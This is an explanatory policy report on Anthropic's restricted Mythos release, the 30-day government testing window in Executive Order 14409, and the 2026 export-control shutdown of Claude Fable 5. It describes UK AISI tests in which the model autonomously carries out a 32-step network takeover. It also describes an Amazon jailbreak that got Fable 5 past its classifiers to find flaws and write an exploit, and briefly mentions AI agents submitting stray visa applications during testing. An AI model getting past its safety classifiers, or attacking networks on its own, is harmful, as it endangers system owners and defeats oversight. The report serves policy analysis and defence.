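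Anthropic had briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and NIST on Mythos by mid-April, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). A week later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that CISA still could not use the model, although the NSA was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Budget cuts had cost CISA more than a third of its staff, and the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military use. It is unclear whether either caused the delay. By 6 July, 90 days after the announcement, CISA was using Mythos to look for flaws in government code and had found many, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*.

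American intelligence agencies also tried the model on their own systems. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that it had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. In *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Finley (2026) reported a more modest account from an unnamed official, who told the Associated Press that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

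### UK AISI's 32-step network test

Most of the evidence so far comes from the company that built the model. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model, and how worried should we be?* reported that outside security experts agreed the model's abilities mattered, but some doubted the most alarming claims. UK AISI could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models on tests it had been building since 2023.

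In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, UK AISI reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025. Because these tasks test one skill at a time and a real attack links many, UK AISI also used a cyber range, a practice network with weaknesses built in. The range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to complete takeover, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Testers told the model to attack, gave it access to the network and allowed it up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

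| Model | Attempts | Finished all 32 steps | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, April | 10 | 3 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 10 | 6 | not available |

No model had finished the range before. But the three complete attempts raised the average, accounting for 96 of the roughly 220 steps. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

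The result for the later checkpoint comes from a UK AISI post of 13 May, quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. If the two versions were equally capable, a gap at least as wide as that between three and six successes would appear by chance about 37 per cent of the time. Better evidence of improvement comes from a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. The April version never completed it, but the later one did so in 3 of 10 attempts, so the finding about the earlier checkpoint was out of date within about a month.

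Success on a range shows that a model can plan and carry out a long attack without human help once it is inside a weak network, but it doesn't measure how likely the model is to break into a real company. The range had no defenders and no software to detect or block intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a well-monitored company, an alert at the fifth step might have ended the attack. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks. The institute could not say whether the model could also attack well-defended ones.

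Failures are also hard to interpret. The April version got stuck in the office part of Cooling Tower, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial machinery. Its scores were also still rising at the token limit, so an attacker who could afford more tokens might get further. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, relays Drew Breunig's argument that security may likewise depend mainly on defenders spending more than attackers on finding flaws.

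### Whether the test informed the decision

UK AISI published its evaluation after the decision, between 7 April and 14 April, when Willison linked to it. The testing probably began earlier. Anthropic gave government organisations access to the model before the announcement, and the model's system card includes results from an unnamed outside tester that closely resemble UK AISI's. In that test, an early version became the first model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than 10 hours, but it failed on an industrial cyber range. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, also reports that UK AISI received early access.

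Anthropic probably had some of UK AISI's results by 7 April, and it wrote that it had considered outside tests in its overall assessment of risk. But when it explained the restriction, it cited its own staff's findings, above all the previously unknown flaws and the exploits for them. Within weeks of getting the model, Carlini had advised against releasing it. The result UK AISI published supported a decision Anthropic had already made. An earlier, private version may have strengthened the case for restricting the model, but there is no evidence that it started the discussion or changed the outcome. CAISI's results, if it had any by then, are not public.

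### The argument over restricted release

The case for restriction is that it gives defenders time. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* points out that attackers have left many badly protected systems alone because skilled hackers are expensive. A model that makes hacking cheap removes that protection at once, while repairs take months. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as defenders did from fuzzers (tools that feed random data to programs until they crash), but they worry about the period before then.

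Anthropic therefore gave the model to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Defenders testing a system often have to make the same requests as attackers, so classifiers monitored for misuse but did not block requests, which left the choice of users as the main safeguard.

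Critics object first to that choice, because a private company decided who would be protected early, through what Defense One (2026) called a non-public process, and CISA was not on the list. Anthropic can reply that its partners maintain software that everyone uses, so a repair to Linux also protects a hospital outside Glasswing. This is a good answer for shared software, provided that the hospital installs the update, but it doesn't address flaws in the hospital's own programs. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for three tiers of access, but the programme still belongs to Anthropic.

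Access can also leak beyond the selected group. Bloomberg reported, as Hart relays in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*, that unauthorised users had access to the model from the day of the announcement. A few intruders do less damage than a public release would, but the effectiveness of a restriction depends on the partners' and contractors' security.

Other critics think the delay achieves little because rivals soon catch up. OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it in full that November, by which time alternatives existed. The engineer Chip Huyen doubted at the time that the staged release had been useful, since others could easily replicate the work, as The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalls. In 2026 sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch had brought no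 catastrophe, an argument that Epoch AI set out to check in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*

Anthropic had predicted that the capability would soon spread, and cited this as a reason to start repairs immediately. The lack of known attacks since GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence, since it could also reflect safeguards, repairs already made or attacks that nobody has noticed yet. Still, a restriction is much less useful once a rival has released an equally capable model.

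The head start was short for the amount of patching needed. At the announcement, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws found, partly because people had to verify the worst ones before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing its details. For a flaw reported on 7 April, that period ended on 20 August, ten weeks after the launch of Fable 5. By then, unpatched software depended for protection on Fable 5's safeguards and no longer on restricting public access to models of this class.

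### The dated chain

| Step | Date in 2026 | What happened | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | From 24 February | Anthropic's staff found that the model could discover unknown flaws and write exploits for them | Date of the first serious finding |
| Warning inside the company | Early March | Carlini advised colleagues not to release the model yet | Who acted on his note |
| Warning to government | Before 7 April, reportedly by 29 March | Anthropic briefed senior American officials | Exact dates and most recipients; when it told British officials |
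| Government test | Probably began before 7 April; published by 14 April | UK AISI found that the model could complete its 32-step attack | Start of testing; when Anthropic got the results |
| Decision | By 7 April | Anthropic decided against general release | Date and person |
| Change | 7 April | Anthropic limited access to Glasswing partners, for cybersecurity work only | Full list of partners and how Anthropic chose them |
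| Wider access | By 6 July | CISA was using the model on government code | Date CISA got access |

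## Executive Order 14409 and the 30-day testing window

Anthropic decided for itself when to warn the federal government about Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, and who would get the model first. CISA was not among the first recipients. Fifty-six days after the announcement, on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which seeks earlier government access to frontier models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* treats the order as a response to Mythos and other increasingly powerful models. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq (2026) calls it a notable departure for an administration that had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day in office.

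### The procedure

Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking skills and a voluntary framework for developers. A model would go through the following steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is developing is a "covered frontier model", meaning one with advanced cyber capabilities.
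2. Agencies run the classified benchmark and compare the result with a threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials.
4. The developer gives agencies access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
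5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which are organisations that get the model before the public does.

Agencies presumably need some access to a model before the 30-day window opens, since they can hardly benchmark it without running it. None of the steps before the window has a deadline, so a slow determination could delay a developer for longer than the window itself. It helps that a developer can ask for a determination while a model is still in training, but an early checkpoint may score below a threshold that the finished model would meet.

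The order is unclear about what the NSA director decides. The clause that gives the director "such a determination" follows a sentence about the threshold, the designation of models and the sharing of results, so the director may control all three. CAISI has a much smaller role. Its parent agency, NIST, helps design the framework, but the director does not have to consult NIST about a designation. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus would not be covered unless it was also good at breaking into computers.

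### What the 30 days limit

Many reports describe the testing window imprecisely. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describes access before models are "released more broadly, pending the federal review", which suggests that a company has to wait for a result. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) refers to "a window of 30 days", as if the length were fixed.

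The order sets a maximum of 30 days for testing, and the developer does not need anyone's approval to proceed when testing ends. Suppose a company plans to give a covered model to its partners on 1 October. It can give the agencies access on 1 September, or on 24 September, which gives them a week. On 1 October it can go ahead whatever the agencies have found, because Section 3 creates no power to require a licence, preclearance or permit. The public release comes later, on a date the company chooses.

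A longer window isn't necessarily safer, because it can also delay defenders. The window comes before the release to partners, so a bank or open-source maintainer that would have used the model to look for flaws has to wait while the government tests it.

### How 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), he told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) says he reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The abandoned draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware, and an early draft would have made the review mandatory.

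Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. This is compatible with the accounts of a shortened window if the number of days was one of the few changes. Trump explained the delay by saying he did not want the government to slow innovation, and the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) mentions disagreements inside the administration over timing. So the window shrank mainly because industry and its allies objected to the wait. None of these accounts explains why it became 30 days rather than 45 or 60, and nobody seems to have based the number on how long a test takes.

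The shorter window may still have been the better choice. Anthropic's staff got Mythos on 24 February. If a 90-day window had opened that day, partners such as Apple and the Linux Foundation would have waited until 25 May to start looking for flaws. A 30-day window would have ended on 26 March, around the time the partners probably got the model.

### Protections for developers

Developers who hand over an unreleased model risk losing their most valuable secrets. The order makes agencies' access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

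The order does not specify whether an agency may hold its own copy of the model, when it must delete the copy, or whether it may use the model in operations against foreign targets. A company whose secrets leaked could not sue under the order, because the order creates no rights that a court can enforce. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create a tempting target.

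The protections can save time if a developer and the government agree on standard terms once, because lawyers then don't have to negotiate them for every model. But a strict nondisclosure rule could delay a warning to CISA or to British testers.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that officials would discuss it with industry the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Semafor reported that officials had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-source developers were largely left out. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*,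 considers this a benefit to the big companies, which can plan their launches around rules that smaller rivals have to guess.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, 40 days after it was due, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Press accounts of the administration's later steps, up to 3 December, do not mention its publication. Neither the agencies nor the companies have to publish test results or disclose who took part.

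Participation is almost as hard to establish. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and he called the process "productive". DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part. According to Semafor, Politico's sources described a narrower review that covers only American developers' top products and exempts cheaper models. Wider access would help the NSA catch a dangerous model whose developer had not thought to ask for a determination. It would also put more models in the queue, and the order provides no new money for testers.

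### Secrecy, rules and speed

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that a government may reasonably review powerful models before release, but objects to a review that depends on relationships and discretion. She proposes unclassified thresholds, a time limit after which the developer may release the model by default, written reasons for every outcome, and a right of appeal. She also wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took, and what they concluded.

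A public threshold would save time at the start. American export rules have long published limits, such as the length of encryption keys, so that companies could tell whether they needed a licence while the government's methods stayed classified. With a secret threshold, every developer near the frontier has to ask, and agencies spend days on models that were never going to qualify. The comparison is imperfect because developers can't choose how good a model will be at hacking the way engineers choose the length of a key. Anthropic found out how well Mythos could hack only by testing it.

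The amount of computation used in training is easier to know in advance. California's failed bill SB 1047 and earlier federal rules set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵. De Mooy regards such a threshold only as a first screen, because further training that uses little computation can make a model more capable without taking it over the threshold. If a public computation screen were followed by a secret hacking test, most developers would know early whether to expect a review, and the test questions would not be revealed.

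The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. A developer who has seen them can train a model on them, even by accident, and the model's score then means little. Publishing the questions would also show foreign intelligence services what American agencies consider dangerous. But neither reason applies to the length of a review or the number of models reviewed.

A Semafor columnist defends the framework on different grounds, while conceding that a secret process does not inspire confidence. The columnist argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start. A head start could be valuable in both attack and defence, and a state would want to keep it private. The administration's actions fit this reading. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry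 to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

A head start gets information to government defenders sooner, but it may delay that information for everyone else. The NSA collects intelligence as well as defending networks, and its advantage lasts only while others lack the model. It therefore has some reason to keep a useful flaw to itself and use the full testing window. There is no evidence that the NSA has done this, but outsiders couldn't tell because the durations and outcomes of the tests are secret.

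Fixed time limits would change the written rules less than they seem to, because developers can already release when the 30 days are over. De Mooy objects to what happened in practice. In the two months after the order, the government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's newest models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. Nobody had defined when the testing period started, what justified an extension or what happened when the period ended. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), suggested that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. That advice is useful only if 30 days is really the limit. A hard limit also carries a risk, because agencies that run out of time lose their say over the release even if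 their early results are alarming. De Mooy would let them continue a restriction if they cited a legal power and gave their reasons.

Written reasons take time to draft and declassify. Engineers need the exact prompts to start a repair, so the fastest approach would be to send the prompts immediately and publish the explanation later.

### Whether 30 days is enough

UK AISI's tiers of testing are the best measure of whether 30 days is enough. The automated tests and the manual follow-up fit into that time, but full red-teaming does not. The window is therefore long enough for a model that raises few concerns but probably too short for one that raises many. The Congressional Research Service also lists, as one of the order's possible gaps, a review that is too short to identify the risks.

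Agencies can work around the limit by preparing their tests beforehand and, if the developer agrees, by continuing to test while the partners use the model. A strong warning can also come early, as Carlini's did about Mythos.

The more serious gap is that the order limits the time for access but not the time between a finding and a decision. If NSA testers discover on day 6 that a model can take over a well-defended network, they don't have to tell the developer at all, because they share assessments "as appropriate". No one at the company has to receive the result, respond to it or explain a decision to release anyway, so even a fast and accurate test may not affect the release.

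The agencies' influence comes mainly through the choice of trusted partners. After a bad result, they could press for a shorter list or one with more hospitals and water companies. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with early access by August and found no published criteria for choosing them. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this role against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic has particular reason to worry because the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk".

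### Bills that would attach a decision to the test

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to close this gap. Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days for its review and let it take up to 30 more, according to MeriTalk. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking.

The bill would make the NSA's recommendations generally binding and still limit the wait to 60 days. It would also require another review after a "substantial modification", which might include a thorough repair. A developer who retrained a model to fix problems the NSA had found could therefore face a second wait.

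Anthropic has pitched its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report. The bill would require outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment if they found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Commerce could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

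The 72-hour reporting deadline begins when the assessment ends, so an evaluator who found a danger on day 6 of a 30-day assessment could lawfully report it on day 33. The requirement to go to court protects companies from arbitrary orders but adds further delay. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

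Other proposals would give officials more direct power. A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senate negotiators drafted a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on an AI bill in September (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

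Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, and bills not passed by early January lapse when the new Congress meets. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is already reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting. The election has made mandatory rules more likely, but Trump can veto them.

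### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by 1 February 2027. Its report is to cover standards for advanced models, and its charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

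Clayton's example, reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), was 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted to the State Department during testing. Mandatory reporting of such events would speed up warnings about harm that has already begun, but would not require anyone to act on test results before release. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, goes a little further in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, where he suggests that outside auditors report to company boards while officials check compliance. Companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

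A public statement of 2 December provides a rare example of companies and the agencies sharing findings. American developers had disclosed discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies did not name the affected systems or give the date of the disclosures, so outsiders cannot tell how long the assessment took. It is also unclear whether the companies used the order's framework or contacted the agencies outside it.

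### The dated chain

| Step | Who acts | Date or time limit | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | NSA, CISA, Treasury and other agencies | Due 1 August 2026; official confirmed completion on 3 August | Contents; date of first use |
| Request | Developer | No limit; OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra by early September | Full list of participants |
| Designation | NSA director | No limit | Threshold; models designated |
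| Finding | Agencies with access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Test results; length of each review |
| Warning | NSA, "as appropriate" | No limit | When developers hear, and what |
| Decision | Developer | No limit; the order requires no decision | Part that test results play |
| Change | Developer and government choose trusted partners | Before release to those partners | Criteria for choosing partners |

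## Claude Fable 5: a model withdrawn three days after launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order creating the voluntary testing window. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and that evening Anthropic shut it off for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. The warning that prompted the ban came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, and reached the cabinet through a phone call between executives and officials rather than through CAISI.

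### Testing before the launch

Fable 5 is one of two versions of the same model. Anthropic gave the other, Mythos 5, only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners because it lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 had the same underlying hacking skill, so its safety for general use depended on those safeguards. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

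The most important safeguards were classifiers, which Anthropic set to block dangerous requests, ambiguous ones, and some that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group a safety margin. Because of it, someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only harmless material. The margin was wider than in any earlier launch, so the model refused more requests from ordinary programmers.

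The US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic doesn't say how many of those hours the US government spent or which US agency did the work. CAISI is the most likely, but it has not published its results.

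The two sides disagree about what the government said before the launch. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to the company had earlier claimed only that Anthropic notified the government several times and the government did not object. Officials say they had told Anthropic that the release would be the first test case for the executive order, and they later accused the company of failing to "honor" it. But the order gave no agency the power to approve a release, and its testing framework was not due until August. Without a written record of what the testers had found acceptable, the government's lack of objection could be taken as approval.

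### From Amazon to the White House

Soon after the launch, Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to look for security flaws in software, which its classifiers should have blocked. The model identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan, though the date is not public.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, adding that he was also worried about the hacking capabilities of other companies' frontier models.

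Amazon shared its research report with officials that night, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear what those companies had found. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that they too had found a workaround, while Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. None of these accounts mentions the government testing the jailbreak before the order.

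### The afternoon of 12 June

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. Engineers could hardly have retrained and retested a classifier in 90 minutes, so in practice the government was demanding removal.

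Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm, nearly three hours after the deadline. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

By then Anthropic had reviewed a report from Amazon that it believed was the basis for the order. It couldn't be sure, because the government had given it only verbal evidence and the letter contained no details of the jailbreak. The company's engineers could explain why the report did not alarm them, but they didn't know whether officials knew of something worse.

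Amodei and his colleagues told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that people could get the same results from other models. The next day David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Sources close to Anthropic deny that it refused. Both sides may be describing the same conversation, since an official who has set a 90-minute deadline will probably treat the argument that a flaw isn't serious as a refusal.

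### Export control as an off switch

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of such controls to AI models unprecedented.

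American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The order therefore covered a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers as well as customers abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off American users too.

The order was poorly suited to the problem, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have kept Fable 5 online for Americans without fixing the jailbreak. The order also kept Anthropic's foreign engineers, who might have helped with the fix, from accessing the model until Lutnick exempted them on 26 June. Nobody has published how much this delayed the fix.

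Its legal basis is also doubtful. Customers use these models over the internet without receiving a copy, and export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. On 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter to the department raising questions about this new use of its powers.

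But export control suited an administration in a hurry better than the executive order signed ten days earlier, which ruled out mandatory licences. A person familiar with the matter told Axios the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". An administration official said that it would apply to models at or above the level of Mythos.

### A second reason for the order

The jailbreak can explain the action against Fable 5 but not the action against Mythos 5. Mythos 5's users already had the model without the relevant safeguards, so they didn't need a jailbreak.

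Lutnick gave the same reason for both models, writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of them. The administration had already been worried about who was using Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that after the government approved a list of 111 organisations, Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Some accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

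Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Axios reported that the administration had threatened export controls over this dispute a couple of weeks before the order, and the Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5's launch. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one source who said the suspected access was part of the reason for the order.

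Lutnick's letter came only about a day after Jassy's call, but the government's concern began earlier. Some officials already wanted the controls, and Amazon's report gave them a pressing reason to act.

### Eighteen or nineteen days

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. That day more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Nicholas Carlini, who had advised against releasing the first Mythos model, was one of three Anthropic staff due to meet Commerce officials on Monday. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint way of judging jailbreaks.

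On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited "significant progress" but kept the controls on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

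Some sources count 18 days, from the order to the lifting of the controls, and others count 19, from the shutdown to the return of Fable 5. The approved American organisations waited 14 days for permission to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that the rest may yield information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

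The company doesn't say how many tests there were or whether they included variations on the technique. A high blocking rate also protects less well against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are probably not independent, and a long run of blocked requests might alert Anthropic's monitors.

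The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which is less capable at hacking than Mythos 5. Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that they allow some work on vulnerabilities in source code.

According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only public source for that verdict, which favours it. If its account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had considered too weak to leave in place. CAISI may still have found the new version better, but no comparison is public.

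### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

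This is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because tasks that every model can do don't show whether the same prompts could unlock Fable 5's rarer skills. To find out, testers would have to try the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Neither side has published such a test. Officials told reporters that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities, and Fox Business described these as the full abilities of the more advanced model, but the administration has released no evidence for this.

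Anthropic also played down the exploit. Its statement of 12 June mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and the company later described the work as routine defence. Yet Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. Other models could easily produce the same demonstration, but it was still a sign that the classifiers did not block all exploit development.

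Anthropic's wider objection was that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every company. Other models would fail that standard too, since testers have found jailbreaks in every model they have seriously attacked. But the administration told Axios that it did not see other models as national security threats, because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. A narrow jailbreak matters more in a more capable model, so the government could apply a stricter standard to the strongest models without halting the rest. Press accounts say that during the talks it demanded safeguards nobody can bypass, which would be unreasonable even for the strongest models because no developer knows how to build them.

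On the published evidence, Amazon's finding justified a quick repair and a test with harder tasks, but not cutting off every user, unless the government had evidence it has kept secret. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

### A severity scale and a technical channel

In its account of the repair, Anthropic proposed a common way to rate jailbreaks, much as the software industry rates ordinary security flaws. It was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Fortune (2026) remarked on the absence of OpenAI from the initial group. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores determine the level:

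- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- **Breadth:** how many different attacks it works for
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique

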